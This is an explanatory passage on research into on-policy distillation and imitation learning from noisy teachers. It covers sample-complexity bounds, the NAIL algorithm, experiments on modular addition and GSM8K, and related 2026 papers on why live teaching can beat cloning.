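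Sriraman and colleagues point out that limits on what the student can represent do not explain one of the main successes of on-policy distillation. The teacher is often a model with the same architecture as the student and extra reinforcement learning, so the student can represent the teacher's policy. On-policy distillation still outperforms training on the teacher's text, and they suggest that the teacher's mistakes explain this advantage.

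In their model, the learner tries to match the performance of a clean expert but only has access to a noisy version of that expert. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner is given η and the noise distribution, so it can account for the noise when it fits a policy.

For a deterministic clean expert, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to

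(1 − η)^−(T+2).

With η = 0.1, this factor is about 240 for T = 50 and about 46,000 for T = 100. With η = 0.01 and T = 50, it is only 1.7, so the noise matters mainly when η is larger than about 1/T.

A path with 50 junctions shows where this growth comes from. Suppose two candidate policies agree at the first 49 junctions and differ only at the last. At each of the first 49, the noisy expert has a 10 percent chance of entering a dead end, where both candidates act alike. Only about one in 175 of its runs reaches the last junction. With 100 demonstrations, there is a 56 percent chance that none gets there, and any offline learner must then guess between the two candidates.

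The candidates agree on the first 49 junctions, so a learner with a live expert can reach the last junction on its own in every run and ask the expert what to do there. Suppose noise replaces 10 percent of the expert's answers with a coin toss between the two exits. The answer is then right 95 percent of the time, so a few runs are enough to choose between the candidates.

An expert's mistakes do less harm in live teaching than in recorded demonstrations. A live expert's wrong answer corrupts one label, but nobody carries it out, so it does not change the learner's next state. In a demonstration, the mistake also changes every state that follows. Recording the expert's intended actions, as DART does, avoids part of this problem.

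### How many live runs are enough

Sriraman and colleagues' general live algorithm, NAIL, gives each candidate policy a weight. In each round it runs a mixture of the candidates, asks the noisy expert for an action in every state, and increases the weights of candidates that predicted the answers well. The number of runs it needs grows as T² instead of exponentially. Their lower bound does not rule out a better algorithm whose number of runs grows only as T.

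A second algorithm handles unknown noise if the clean expert is deterministic. Let α be an upper limit on η, and let ρ be the highest probability that the noise gives to any action. The algorithm requires

α(1 + ρ) < 1.

This makes the right action always the expert's most common answer, since the expert gives it with probability at least 1 − α and gives any wrong action with probability at most αρ. The number of runs then does not depend on the horizon.

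The table compares these guarantees for a million candidate policies, a noise level of 0.1 and a target squared Hellinger distance of 0.1 from the clean expert. It omits constant factors and uses ρ = 0.1 for the algorithm with unknown noise.

| Expert and learner | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean deterministic expert, demonstrations only | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Noisy deterministic expert, demonstrations only | 33,000 | 6.4 million | 240 billion |
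| Any noisy expert, live, known noise | 4.3 million | 17 million | 68 million |
| Noisy deterministic expert, live, unknown noise | 170 | 170 | 170 |

For short runs, the general guarantee for live teaching is weaker than the one for cloning a deterministic expert, although it also covers experts who act at random. Live teaching helps most clearly when the expert is deterministic, because it almost cancels the harmful effect of the noise.

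If the clean expert acts at random, a guarantee independent of the horizon also requires that the noise not produce rare actions much more often than the candidate policies do. Suppose one candidate never turns left at a junction and another does so 1 percent of the time. In clean data, a single left turn rules out the first candidate. If the noise replaces 10 percent of actions with a coin toss, the two candidates' noisy versions turn left 5 and 5.9 percent of the time, and distinguishing them takes about 25 times as much data. Without a limit on this effect, the guarantee must depend somewhat on the horizon, even with a live expert.

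### Tests on addition and school mathematics

Sriraman and colleagues first trained a small transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The network had to write down each running total. At each total, the noisy teacher had a 20 percent chance of writing a random digit from 0 to 6, which could be right by luck. After its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3 percent of the teacher's demonstrations were correct throughout.

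One experiment compared cloning with two standard versions of on-policy distillation and two versions based on NAIL. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from three million examples, while both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy. Each result held in three repeated runs.

Both live methods trained on the student's own text, but they generated it differently. Standard on-policy distillation samples each token at random from the student's predictions, while the NAIL versions always take the most likely token. In this task, one wrong total in the student's text made all of the teacher's later answers random, so a live teacher helped only when the student avoided unnecessary mistakes.

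The ranking of the methods changed between the clean and noisy teachers, which is good evidence that noise can make live teaching better than cloning. But the researchers deliberately chose a very damaging kind of noise. In some milder versions of the task, a little noise made cloning learn faster, possibly because the network saw a wider range of states.

The second test used the GSM8K mathematics problems. The student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and the teacher was one with 1 billion. Training used 400,000 separate problems. The researchers added noise by raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. The teacher solved 59.9 percent of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where it often wrote meaningless characters.

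At temperature 1, all four live methods did substantially better than cloning. The best two raised the student's accuracy from 9.1 percent to about 40 percent. Like cloning, these two trained on tokens sampled from the teacher, and they used the same loss. The main difference was that the student, rather than the teacher, had written the preceding text, so this is fairly direct evidence that training on the student's own text helps. We can't tell from this result why it helps, because the student was much smaller than the teacher and the teacher also made many mistakes.

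At temperature 4, cloning left the student worse than before training, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. The paper's main text says that only one of the NAIL versions learned, but its appendix reports that both exceeded the student's original accuracy.

### How closely the noise model matches real training

Nobody knows the exact noise distribution of a human driver or a language model, and the experiments did not use such knowledge. The student learned to match the noisy teacher's predictions directly, then always chose its own most likely token. This method can work when the right token is still the teacher's most likely one, but it cannot correct a mistake that the teacher usually makes.

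In the model, the noise in the teacher's answers is random at every step. A teacher with a misconception would instead give the same wrong answer every time, so asking again would not help. If the learner doesn't know how the noise behaves, it may be unable to tell the teacher's mistakes from the policy it should copy.

The theorems also assume a finite set of candidate policies. This matters less when the number of runs needed depends only on the logarithm of the set's size, and Sriraman and colleagues expect standard arguments to extend the results to infinite sets. But their horizon-free algorithm for experts who act at random needs a number of runs proportional to the size of the set. Even a tiny neural network has far too many possible settings for this, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

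Finally, the general theorems use the same noise level η in every state, but real teachers may be less reliable in unfamiliar states, as when a language model has to continue a student's faulty text. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the student and teacher take turns writing and checking, which keeps the text closer to what the teacher knows. This method outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics.

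### Limited learners, noisy teachers and other causes

A limited learner is the more plausible explanation when a robot has different sensors from its teacher, or when a small language model imitates a much larger one. Noise is more plausible when the student and teacher have the same architecture and the responses are long. Both can occur together, as in the GSM8K test. The addition test separates them better, because cloning worked well there until the researchers added noise.

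Neither explains all the behaviour of on-policy distillation. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the noisy-expert theorem does not directly explain why the method can be fragile in practice. The paper points to a difference between the usual training losses. When a student learns from several teachers, the offline loss leads it towards the ordinary average of their probabilities. The on-policy loss leads it towards a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities together, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 1.

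Suppose a question has two possible answers. One teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and another gives each answer 0.5. The ordinary average for the right answer is 0.70, and the normalized geometric average is 0.75. If the second teacher instead gives the right answer only 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 but the normalized geometric average is 0.09. On-policy training can therefore better preserve one teacher's good knowledge when the others are uninformative, but one badly mistaken teacher can do more damage. Di and colleagues also count the student's original model as a teacher, so the same effect can arise with only one external teacher.

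Some gains may not depend on the teacher's knowledge. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained only on the least probable fifth of the student's tokens. Replacing the teacher's scores on those tokens with a fixed penalty worked about as well, so making the student less likely to write improbable tokens was enough to explain the gain in that case.

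The teacher's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much it helps. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved the student even on training problems the teacher never solved. A teacher trained the same way as the student did not help, even on problems it always solved. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps, so the first result is compatible with a noisy teacher. The second result shows that removing mistakes is not enough if the teacher has nothing new to teach.

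Sabbaghi and colleagues address both limited students and unreliable teachers by giving more weight to the teacher's suggested tokens that raise the student's own chance of success. A step that only the teacher could follow through therefore counts for little. The method outperformed standard distillation and reinforcement learning in tests on mathematics, programming and medical questions.
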